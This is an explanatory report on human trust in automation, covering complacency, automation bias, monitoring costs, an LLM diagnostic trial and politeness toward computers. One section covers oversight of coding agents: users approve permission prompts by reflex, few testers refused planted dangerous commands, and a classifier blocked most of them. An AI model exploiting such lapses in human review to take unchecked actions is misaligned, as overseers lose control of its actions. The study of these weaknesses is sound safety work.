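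Handing the task back to operators from time to time is a more practical way to keep them attentive than making the automation less reliable. In a 1996 experiment that Lee and See describe, ten minutes of manual monitoring substantially improved people's detection of automation failures afterwards. Switching may do little harm to performance. In another part of the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual control after short periods of automation.

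### Omission, commission and silence

A person who misses a gauge fault because the "OK" light is on makes an error of omission, failing to act because the automation gave no prompt. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong prompt or follows wrong advice despite available evidence that contradicts it. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied both as forms of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Lee and See draw on the group's 1998 work for the idea that a highly reliable system makes other cues seem redundant, so people come to think they can delegate the whole task.

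Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias affects experts and beginners, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They attribute it partly to the same lapses of attention as complacency. Such lapses may be enough to explain why the second officer of the Royal Majesty failed to compare the GPS with Loran-C, an error of omission, but they explain less well why he did nothing about lookouts' reports that he had acknowledged.

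In 2001, Joachim Meyer drew a related distinction for warnings. An operator complies with an alarm by acting when it sounds, and relies on it by doing nothing while it is silent. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than in the rest of this report, but it is useful because an alarm can deserve very different levels of trust when it sounds and when it is silent.

The fault alarm from the first section gives about ten false alarms for each real fault, but when it is silent, the chance of a fault is only about 1 in 99,000. An operator should therefore be sceptical when it sounds and almost completely confident when it is silent. A single rating of her trust in the alarm could not capture both.

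Moving the threshold usually improves one of the two and worsens the other. Suppose a less sensitive setting detects 90% of faults instead of 99%, and cuts false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of normal checks. An alarm is now real 47% of the time instead of 9%, but the chance of a fault during silence has risen about tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a missed fault would be and on whether operators had been ignoring the old alarm.

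According to Lee and See, Meyer found that people were more cautious with automation that signals when something is wrong than with automation that signals that all is well. In Parasuraman's cockpit study, operators had trouble with the "all is well" signal, because the green light stayed on during every failure they had to catch.

### When checking less is the right choice

"Complacency" is a criticism, and Moray objected in 2003 that operators described this way may be behaving sensibly. According to Lee and See's summary of his view, operators may weigh the time and effort of monitoring against the probability of failure, in which case it is optimal to check a reliable machine only occasionally. Moray called such behaviour eutactic.

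A simple calculation shows what he had in mind. An operator checks a machine every T hours, and each check costs c. Faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, and an undetected fault does damage h per hour. A fault goes unnoticed for half the checking interval on average, so the expected cost per hour is

c/T + λhT/2.

As checks become rarer, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at T = √(2c/λh).

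Suppose a check takes one minute, and an undetected fault wastes 50 minutes of work per hour. If a fault occurs once in 100 hours, the operator should check every 2 hours to minimize lost time. If the machine is 100 times more reliable, with one fault in 10,000 hours, she should check every 20 hours, and a fault will go unnoticed for 10 hours on average. If she checked this machine every 2 hours instead, she would lose about five times as much time to checks and faults combined. An investigator who arrived after a fault would still probably call her complacent for checking every 20 hours.

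To show that someone monitors badly, one therefore has to know how often they looked and how often looking would have been worthwhile, because missed faults alone are not enough evidence.

Some details of the cockpit experiment support Moray's position. The faults corrected themselves after 10 seconds, so a miss did no lasting harm. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, though they also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it. Someone who glances at the gauges every 25 seconds will catch at most about 40% of faults that last 10 seconds, and missing the rest may have been a reasonable trade-off for steering well.

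One result is harder to reconcile with his view. People using the constant 56.25% reliable automation had seven faults to catch in each block, while those using the 87.5% version had two. According to the formula, the first group should have checked nearly twice as often and caught a clearly larger share of the faults. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference, which suggests that people were not adjusting their monitoring to the machine's actual reliability. But with only 24 people divided into four subgroups, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

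By this calculation, the officers of the Royal Majesty should have compared the GPS with Loran-C many times before the grounding, because the check was quick and they risked losing the ship.

### Answers that take work to check

Moray's argument applies differently when a machine answers in prose. An operator can check a gauge at a glance, but checking a diagnosis or a legal summary may mean examining the case again or rereading the documents. Checking then takes nearly as much effort as doing the work without the machine.

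Suppose a professional takes 20 minutes to do a task and always gets it right. She can read a machine's answer in 2 minutes, but the answer is wrong 10% of the time. A proper check takes another 15 minutes and catches every error. If she finds one, she does the task herself. The table gives her average minutes per task, including time lost to uncaught errors.

| What she does | An error costs 60 minutes | An error costs 300 minutes |
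|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 8 | 32 |
| Checks every answer in 15 minutes | 19 | 19 |
| Does the work herself | 20 | 20 |
| Checks every answer, if a check took 1 minute | 5 | 5 |

If a check takes one minute, she should check every answer once an error would set her back more than 30 minutes. With 15-minute checks, the threshold rises to 170 minutes. She does best to accept every answer, right or wrong, when an error would set her back less than that. Otherwise she should check them all, but the machine then saves her only a minute per task, and someone in that position might skim an answer and count that as a check.

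*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the best evidence on what professionals do with wrong answers of this kind, from a single-blind randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June 20 to August 15, 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant mistakes into some of the other group's.

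The physicians exposed to mistakes did significantly worse. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the mistakes appeared in three of the six cases, and these physicians' diagnostic scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The newsletter also reports an effect of 14 percentage points, although those averages differ by 11.6. A statistical adjustment may explain the discrepancy. For the physicians' leading diagnosis alone, the difference between the groups was 18.3 points.

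If the flawed suggestions lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points, using the smaller figure. The physicians had taken a course on AI, used it voluntarily and could reject anything it produced. The result supports the older finding that training does not prevent automation bias, but it cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

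The newsletter misleadingly describes the loss as a reduction "from AI exposure". Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial measures the harm done by wrong advice compared with correct advice. It does not show whether physicians do better or worse with a language model than without one.

The effect in practice also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Half the cases contained planted errors. If only one case in 20 did, and physicians reacted to each error the same way, the average loss would be about 1 point. They might do worse, since the cockpit experiments suggest that people check output less carefully after a long run of correct results. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists other conditions that could increase overreliance in a clinic, including lack of time, fatigue and financial incentives that favour speed. But a clinic also has colleagues, test results and patients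 who return when a treatment fails, and these may expose errors that would go unnoticed in a written case.

### Supervising a software agent

An agent here is an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A user can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let it work and interrupt when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, choose between the two as they gain experience.

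Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary.

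That is plausible, and it differs from the simple picture in which attention fades as trust grows. But the increase can be read in other ways. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The figures also count interruptions per turn, so if experienced users set longer tasks, they may interrupt no more often per hour of work. And many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

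The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data on automatic approval cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published in mid-February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would mostly have stopped long before that. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the shift may simply be users changing a default setting that requires approval for every action. It also notes that the data come from one company's product and that a model made the classifications.

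More automatic approval does not necessarily mean overreliance. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent improved that much, people had good reason to intervene less.

Users also depend on the agent to stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. In Meyer's terms, someone who lets the agent run until it asks a question is relying on its silence. This is safe only if the agent asks at the right moments, and Anthropic cautions that it may not.

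The February study could not measure how many errors users let through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence. Users approved 97% of the prompts for permission to take a single action, and the company suspects that many were clicking by reflex. The percentage alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the actions if 97% were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were not approving everything.

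In one experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment, and at one point the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the 5% figure may partly reflect which testers got that far.

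These testers had less to lose than ordinary users, because the code was not theirs. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic check as an alternative to human approval. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

Moray's reasoning applies here too. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to read a command properly, and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. A user would then spend almost 28 hours reading for each dangerous command she caught. That is worth doing to protect a company's production database, but not to protect a scratch file. If the prompts look the same in both cases, she has to read the harmless ones carefully to catch the serious ones. A plan covers many actions at once, which may be why users scrutinize plans more than individual commands.

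Anthropic's automatic check uses a classifier, a program that allows or blocks each action. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the human testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it let through. The company made it the default for new sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026. Users who accept the default no longer see most routine prompts, so when the classifier doesn't block an action, they rely on it being right.

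## How people respond to machines that use words

Operators had little to judge the pump in the pasteurization plant by except what it did. Designers of a machine that uses words can also change the phrasing, voice or timing of its messages without changing how well it does its job. If people trust one of two equally capable versions more than the other, their trust cannot be right for both. An experiment comparing two such versions shows that manner affects trust, but researchers also have to know how good the machine is to tell which group's trust is closer to what it deserves.

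### ELIZA and the illusion of understanding

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the conversational program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. People typed to it on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and it typed back. Weizenbaum (1966) compared the program to a foreigner who has a good ear but little English. When the foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", he understands only "I am" but, to seem interested, asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He can form this reply whatever the rest of the sentence means.

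ELIZA worked the same way. It scanned each sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the most important one according to a template, and put the pieces back together with a stock phrase. Whoever wrote the script ranked the keywords. "Everybody" outranked "I", for example, because people who talk about everybody often have someone specific in mind. When a user typed "I know everybody laughed at me", the program could therefore ask who in particular they were thinking of. If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to one of the user's earlier remarks.

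ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise credited the program with knowledge and insight that, according to Weizenbaum, they had contributed themselves. In Lee and See's terms, they inferred a process, in this case understanding, from the form of the replies.

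Weizenbaum wrote that some users had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many or how anyone had tried to convince them. The title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes another reaction. A wish for privacy is hard to interpret, because a user may simply not want other people to read what she types.

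Weizenbaum suggested that when a reply is hard to make sense of, the speaker may explain it away and even think more highly of the other party. If these explanations pile up and contradict one another, the illusion may collapse all at once. In the equations for trust in the pump, by contrast, each fault lowers trust immediately. If Weizenbaum was right, a user's trust in a conversational system could hold steady, or even rise, through a run of poor answers. He had no measurements to support this, but he proposed experiments in which researchers would degrade the program step by step to find out when people stopped believing in it.

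Weizenbaum also saw why ELIZA mattered beyond conversation. People were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding and so, perhaps, of judgment worth believing. It could not show that people would follow bad advice, because it gave hardly any.

### Social rules without belief

Some of Weizenbaum's users apparently thought they were conversing with a person. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford argued that people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" theory, or CASA.

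The best-known test concerns politeness. Reeves and Nass (1996) suggest that if one of them phoned a reader to ask what she thought of their book, she would probably say it was fine, but she might be less kind about it to someone else. If people are polite to computers too, they should rate a computer more highly when the computer itself asks for the rating.

The first politeness experiment appeared in 1994. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it and describes the procedure in detail:

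1. A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It asked how much they already knew about each one, and the experimenter told them that it would choose further facts to suit them. In reality, everyone saw the same facts in the same order.
2. The computer then set a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. Participants thought the questions had correct answers, but they did not.
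3. The computer told everyone that they had got 8 of the 12 right, and praised its own teaching.
4. Participants rated the teaching and the scoring on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Some answered on the computer that had taught them and others on an identical computer in another room. A third group used pencil and paper.

The design removed most other reasons for being nice to a machine. The program had no face or voice, and called itself "this computer" rather than "I". The participants used computers daily, and many could program, so they were unlikely to think the program had feelings. The experimenters compared groups instead of asking people whether they were being polite, so they could detect politeness that participants were unaware of. Nass reported that people in these experiments firmly denied responding socially.

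In the original experiment, participants gave an average rating of 5.6 when they answered on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 when they answered on the other one. Answers given on the teaching computer also varied less from person to person, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Nass, Moon and Carney later reported two studies of the same question in *Are people polite to computers?* (1999).

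Heyselaar summarizes Reeves and Nass's evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, only living things, mainly other people, behaved socially. The human brain therefore responds to social cues automatically, and computers have not been around long enough for this to change. On this account, everyone should respond socially to computers, whatever their age or experience, and the response should not wear off.

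People can be polite to a computer in a questionnaire without trusting it. Someone may tell a computer that its teaching was excellent and then ignore everything it taught her. But if the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone measuring trust, because when a chatbot asks users how much they trust it, their answers will partly reflect politeness.

Other experiments varied the wording. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used very few cues to give computers dominant or submissive personalities. They were testing the theory that people are more attracted to others who resemble them, and found that the 48 participants responded to the computers as they would to people with similar personalities. The same wording could therefore appeal to one user and put off another. Nass also described a telephone system that sometimes misheard callers.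 People thought less of it, and it worked less well, when it blamed the caller than when it blamed something like noise on the line.

The rules people apply may also differ between countries. In Nass's account, Americans gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different computer. People in Japan extended the favour to a second computer only if it was the same brand. If trust works the same way, a user's experience with one product could affect her trust in everything its maker sells, and that trust would have low functional specificity. This is only a possibility, because the experiments measured helping rather than trust.

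### The replication that found no politeness

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people from the participant pool at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She left out the pencil-and-paper group and otherwise followed the original scripts. In the table, "spread" is how much people's answers to each item varied.

| | Asked by the same computer | Asked by a different computer |
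|---|---|---|
| Original, average rating | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication, average rating | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Original, spread | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Replication, spread | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The original comparison had only ten people in each group. With groups that small, a difference is statistically significant only if it is nearly a full standard deviation, so any effect the experiment detected was bound to look large. Its estimate works out at about 1.6 standard deviations. Heyselaar's replication rules out an effect close to that size for the people she tested, but her data are still compatible with a politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

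Her explanation is that the novelty wore off. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers every day mostly wrote documents and e-mails on them, and a computer that taught, tested and praised was new in a way it no longer was thirty years later. She cites other examples. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had disappeared after three weeks. People who chatted regularly with a chatbot "friend" for three weeks rated it less likeable and less believable each time.

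Heyselaar also argues that earlier studies fit the pattern. Experiments found social responses to a voice-operated navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This part of the argument is less convincing, because few people can have been used to chatbots in 2003 and it is easy to decide which machines were novel once the results are known.

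She mentions another possibility herself. People now assume that computers are connected, so participants may have thought the first computer would see what they told the second, and been polite to both. The results fit this explanation surprisingly well. Both groups in the replication gave ratings close to those of the polite group in the original, and the spread of their answers was also closer to that group's. But the samples came from different countries and decades, so the match could easily be a coincidence. Telling participants that the second computer was offline would be a simple way to test this.

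The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while people aged 43 to 51 still do. It attributes this to familiarity and to young people having become desensitized to social cues from computers. Yet people in their forties have also used computers for decades, so if familiarity is the reason, it must matter when in life people acquire it. The older group is roughly the same generation as the students in the original experiment, which fits that idea. However, comparing age groups at one point in time cannot distinguish the effect of generation from that of age.

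It is harder to say what this implies for language models. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, published in August 2026, predicts that the theory will hold for chatbots because they are still an emerging technology and their social cues are stronger than a desktop computer's. The argument about cues is stronger. Nass thought people treated machines socially because of features such as language, voice, responsiveness over time, attention to the user, unpredictability and a role that humans usually fill. Heyselaar's computer had some of these, but it followed a fixed script and had no voice. A current chatbot can have all of them. The argument about novelty weakens as people get used to chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already use them, so by Heyselaar's reasoning the effect should already be fading.

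*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revised version of the theory. In this version, people who spend a lot of time with machines develop social scripts specifically for them and use these instead of the ones they use with people. Someone might then say "please" to a chatbot out of habit without feeling any obligation to spare it criticism. This would explain why an effect found in 1994 could vanish while other social behaviour continued, but allowing the scripts to change also makes the theory harder to refute.

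### One controller under two labels

According to the CASA theory, people apply social rules to computers, but the theory does not imply that they treat computers exactly as they treat people. In experiments that change only whether a partner is labeled a computer or a person, people treat the two differently.

As described earlier, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) used the same controller under both labels in *The dynamics of trust*, so operators could not tell from the pump's record which partner was better. Any difference in how they delegated had to come from what they believed about the partner.

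*The dynamics of trust* reports that operators' beliefs about how trustworthy they seemed to their partner affected how they divided the work only when they thought the partner was a person. Those beliefs have nothing to do with how well the partner runs the pump. An operator who correctly judges a human partner's ability can therefore still divide the work badly because she has misjudged what he thinks of her. She would not make that particular mistake with automation.

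Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found a similar gap in interviews, where they presented the interviewer as either a human or a computer. When people thought the interviewer was human, they made more effort to manage the impression they gave, for example by deferring to the interviewer or trying to engage it. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used a structured text conversation to challenge the view that people behave the same way with a computer as with a person.

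These results are consistent with a weaker version of the theory, in which people treat computers socially, but less so than they treat other people. They also suggest that it matters whether users remember that a conversational system is a machine. Users who do may admit ignorance to it or reject its suggestions more freely than they would with a colleague. If its manner makes them care what it thinks of them, they may start to delegate for the kind of reason that Lewandowsky and colleagues found only with a human partner. Their experiments did not test this because the automation did not talk.

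### Good manners and poor reliability

In 2004, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller asked whether manners matter even in automation that is not designed to seem human. They called such manners "automation etiquette" and used the idea to reinterpret the grounding of the Royal Majesty. A crew would expect an officer responsible for the ship's position to tell them if he lost the satellite signal. The crew took the GPS receiver's silence to mean that all was well, as they might have done with a colleague.

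In their experiment, 16 people, some of them pilots, flew a simulated aircraft. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated aid watched the engines and advised them in text what to check when something seemed wrong. The aid's advice was correct for either 6 or 8 out of 10 malfunctions.

The experimenters also varied how polite the aid was. The polite version gave participants five seconds' warning before it offered advice, said nothing if they were already making the check, and waited for them to finish one query before suggesting the next. The rude version gave no warning, told people to do what they were already doing, and urged the next step before they had finished. In interviews afterwards, several people complained that the rude aid interrupted them, and one wished the computer would wait.

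Reliability and manners both significantly affected how many malfunctions people diagnosed correctly and how much they trusted the aid. People diagnosed malfunctions almost as well with the polite aid that was right 60% of the time as with the rude aid that was right 80% of the time, and their trust ratings followed a similar pattern. They performed best and trusted the aid most when it was both reliable and polite.

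At first sight, this is a clear case of trust losing resolution. People trusted two aids of very different accuracy to a similar degree because the less accurate one was more pleasant to use. If they had followed all the advice, the polite aid would have led them wrong 40 times in 100 and the rude one 20 times.

But participants cannot simply have followed the advice, or they would have done much worse with the polite aid. More likely, the polite version left them time to think and make their own checks. An aid that does not interrupt is more useful, even if its advice is no more accurate. The experiment held accuracy constant but not usefulness, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

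Parasuraman and Miller tested whether any interruption would have done the same harm. They gave four more people general reminders, such as not to forget the engines, that either interrupted them or did not. Interrupting made no significant difference to diagnosis or trust, and the researchers concluded that the specific, redundant nagging had done the damage in the main experiment. Four people are far too few to show that something has no effect. The sixteen in the main experiment are also few for showing that two conditions are equally good, which the researchers acknowledged by calling their evidence preliminary.

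A later study, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), found the opposite effect on reliance. It again used aids that were right 60% or 80% of the time, some of which only interpreted information (stage 2 automation) while others recommended a decision (stage 3). People relied more on automation with bad manners and showed more automation bias. With the most capable aid, which recommended decisions and was right 80% of the time, this improved performance. Bad manners also increased people's workload and lowered their self-confidence.

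The two results are compatible if people can rely on a machine more without trusting it more. In John Lee's model, the use of automation depends on trust minus self-confidence. A machine that keeps pushing people may make them doubt themselves, and they will then use it more even if they trust it no more. People may also give in to a machine that hurries them. In both cases, reliance rises for a reason unrelated to the machine's accuracy, and the added reliance helps if the machine is usually right but hurts otherwise.

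In the 2024 study, manners influenced performance and self-confidence more when the task was less critical. Etiquette may still matter where mistakes can be catastrophic, as Parasuraman and Miller argue, but it seems to matter less there.

### Giving a machine a voice

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, tested a voice along with other human features in a driving simulator. They expected people to trust a machine's competence more if it seemed to have a mind, much as a patient would prefer a thoughtful doctor to a thoughtless one. They divided a hundred people into three groups. The first drove an ordinary car, the second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and the third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice.

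Participants drove for about six minutes and then answered questions about the car. During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out in front of them, causing a crash that the researchers had designed to be nearly unavoidable. Only one person, in the ordinary car, avoided it. The researchers measured how much each driver's heart rate rose and asked observers to judge from video how startled the drivers looked, counting calmer reactions as trust.

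Drivers thought Iris had more of a mind than the nameless car. Iris also scored about half a standard deviation higher on a combined measure of trust, made up of eight questionnaire items and the two reactions to the crash. The paper's title and abstract present this as an increase in trust, but the difference came mainly from the reactions to the crash. On the questionnaire alone, the two self-driving cars differed by about 0.3 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An experiment with some 33 people per group would miss a difference of that size more than half the time.

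Staying calm in a crash may not be a sign of trust. Waytz and colleagues reasoned that people who trust a car will be more relaxed when something alarming happens. But a pleasant voice might relax people without changing their opinion of the car's driving, and the two reactions were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.28). Someone who trusted the car completely might even be more surprised by a collision.

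The experiment also cannot show how much the voice alone mattered, because the car with a voice also had a name and a gender. Both groups in self-driving cars heard much the same instructions, but the experimenter gave them in the nameless-car group, and the car itself gave them in the Iris group. Iris may have seemed to have a mind partly because the experimenter did not interrupt participants' interaction with the car.

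After the crash, drivers blamed Iris less than they blamed the nameless self-driving car. They were right to blame Iris less, because the other driver had caused the crash. The same tendency could be a problem if the machine were at fault and its user had to learn from the mistake.

#### Talking and being talked to

Schroeder and Schroeder (2018), in *Trusting in Machines*, separated speaking to a chatbot from hearing it speak, which usually go together in a spoken conversation. They recruited 304 people on a street near a university in California and had them try Cleverbot on a phone. Half spoke to it and half typed. Independently of that, it either spoke its replies or displayed them as text. Everyone had the same four questions to ask, including a request for a joke and "Are you my friend?"

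The researchers then said they were thinking of developing Cleverbot into a personal assistant, and asked participants which of 12 things they would let it have, such as their location, photos, home address or credit card number. Those who had spoken to it agreed to 6.45 items on average, compared with 5.53 for those who had typed. Hearing its replies rather than reading them made no difference to what participants would share or to how human it seemed.

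Schroeder and Schroeder had predicted that speaking would have an effect because of earlier research on self-control. People who say their choice aloud, for example between an apple and candy, tend to choose more indulgently than people who press a button. Holding back personal information may take self-control too. If that is the explanation, the way people enter their words affects what they do without giving them any information about the machine.

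People who had spoken to Cleverbot did not say that they trusted it more. Here again, behaviour changed but the reported attitude did not, so a survey of trust would have missed the change. However, ticking a box had no consequences, and nobody actually gave out a credit card number. The researchers also point out that people may have agreed to share more because it seemed convenient.

Voice quality is one possible reason why the chatbot's voice made no difference when Iris's features apparently did. Schroeder and Schroeder used the phone's standard synthetic voice, while Iris had recordings of a person. They cite earlier experiments in which people were more likely to believe that a human had written a text if they heard someone read it aloud than if they read it themselves. The effect depended on natural intonation. Actors who read as though the words had no meaning were less convincing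 than actors who read with thought and feeling.

The set-up may also have made Cleverbot seem human already, leaving little for a voice to add. The experimenters introduced it to everyone, including people who only exchanged text with it, as "he" or "she" and said that it had a great personality. It also took turns with them in conversation. The nameless car in the driving simulator had no such introduction and did not converse. The two experiments are consistent with the idea that human features affect people most when they first appear, and less once a machine already seems human, though neither was designed to test that.

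Synthetic speech has improved greatly since 2018, so a null result with a flat voice is poor evidence about assistants that speak with natural rhythm and emphasis. The result for speaking to a machine is more likely to apply to these assistants, because it depends on the user's own speech.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

The closest everyday counterpart to these experiments is choosing between a chatbot and a search engine, which can answer many of the same questions. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed 173 people in the United States about ChatGPT and Google. All of them used Google every day. Of these, 113 also used ChatGPT every day, and the other 60 used it only weekly or monthly.

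| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has a personality or human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.52 | 2.72 |

Daily users of ChatGPT trusted it more and found it more human than other respondents did. Among the daily users, 70% scored high on both questions. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in Google, so daily ChatGPT users are probably not just more trusting of technology in general.

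A survey like this cannot show that human-likeness produces trust. Some people may have found ChatGPT accurate, used it more, and grown used to talking to it, while others may have liked its manner first. More frequent use also gives people more evidence about how good it is. The survey did not test whether anyone's trust was justified.

The last question asks several things at once, so agreement may not mean that people would willingly give up accuracy for a human manner. Someone who prefers ChatGPT might agree without meaning to accept more errors, and someone who does not find it human-like might disagree whatever she thinks about accuracy. Daily users of ChatGPT agreed almost equally when the stated reason was that it was easy to use (3.54) or conversational (3.48), which suggests that they were mostly expressing a general preference for it. Less frequent users, by contrast, were more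 willing to accept errors for a human-like or conversational manner than for ease of use, although on average they disagreed with all three.

Yazan and colleagues also cite earlier work that compared people using ChatGPT with people using Google. The ChatGPT users enjoyed it more and did about as well overall, but they were worse at checking facts and still more inclined to trust the answers. This looks like overtrust, but the conversational format may not have caused it. ChatGPT gives one answer, while a search engine lists pages that may disagree, so the ChatGPT users also saw different information, with fewer contradictions to make them suspicious. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers have to give people identical answers, errors included, and change only whether the answers appear as a conversation or as ordinary text.

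## What an error does to trust

People often lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error. One explanation is that people expect more of machines. In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues reported experiments in which students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid or from a human one. The students said they thought more highly of the automated aid, but they were more likely to neglect its advice than the human's. Dzindolet's group suggested that people have a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines make almost no mistakes, so any error stands out. Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann took up the idea in a 2007 review, arguing that people expect other people to make mistakes and therefore forgive them more easily.

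This can be good reasoning. Suppose a user thinks any adviser has a 90% chance of being sound and a 10% chance of being useless, meaning right only half the time. She also thinks that a sound machine errs once in 100 answers and a sound person once in 10. The table shows how accurate she should expect each adviser to be.

| Adviser | Before any answers | After one error | Correct answers needed to undo the damage |
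|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 94% | 57% | 6 |
| Person | 86% | 76% | 3 |

If a user thinks a sound machine hardly ever errs, she will take a machine's error as strong evidence that it is useless. A person's error is much weaker evidence to her, because even good human advisers make occasional mistakes. After each makes one mistake, she goes from rating the machine above the person to rating it below, although she applied the same rule to both.

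Whether she is right depends on her starting assumption, which suits a pocket calculator that is almost certainly broken if it gets a sum wrong, but not an aid that is right 90% of the time when working as designed. After that aid's first error, she would underestimate its reliability by more than 30 percentage points. If she then stopped using it, she would never see the six correct answers that could change her mind.

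Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested an aid for identifying and managing faults in a simulated control task, and they too found that failures affect trust more than successes do. They varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures also had a stronger effect than successes on complacency and automation bias, so a failure can do some good if it gets people to start checking again.

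### Errors on easy tasks

Errors on tasks that people find easy can do more damage to trust than errors on difficult ones. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people look for targets with the help of an imperfect aid. For some people, the aid erred only on trials that were difficult for a human, while for others it also erred on easy ones. Those who saw easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more, even on the difficult trials. They seem to have reasoned that an aid that missed obvious targets was sure to miss the ones they couldn't see themselves.

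It is fair to infer that a person who misses an obvious target would also miss faint ones, since that person probably has poor eyesight or isn't paying attention. But a machine may find different things hard. It can miss an obvious target because of some quirk in how it processes the picture and still be very good at finding faint ones.

The inference is also harmful, because a machine's errors do the least damage where its user can catch them. Suppose half the targets are easy and half are hard, and two aids each find 80% of targets overall. For each kind of target, the user relies on either herself or the aid, whichever is better.

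| | Easy targets found | Hard targets found | Best result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Aid that errs on both | 80% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Aid that errs only on hard targets | 100% | 60% | 80% |

The aid that makes mistakes on easy targets is more useful to her, because it does well on the hard targets she struggles with, but she is also more likely to stop using it. In ordinary use she may be even more likely to do so, because she will notice most of the errors on easy targets and miss many of those on hard ones, which will make the less useful aid look better than it is.

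### Algorithm aversion

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) named the rejection of machines that err "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and could tie their pay to either an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Before choosing, some saw how the algorithm had performed, some how the human had, some both, and some neither. People who had seen the algorithm perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

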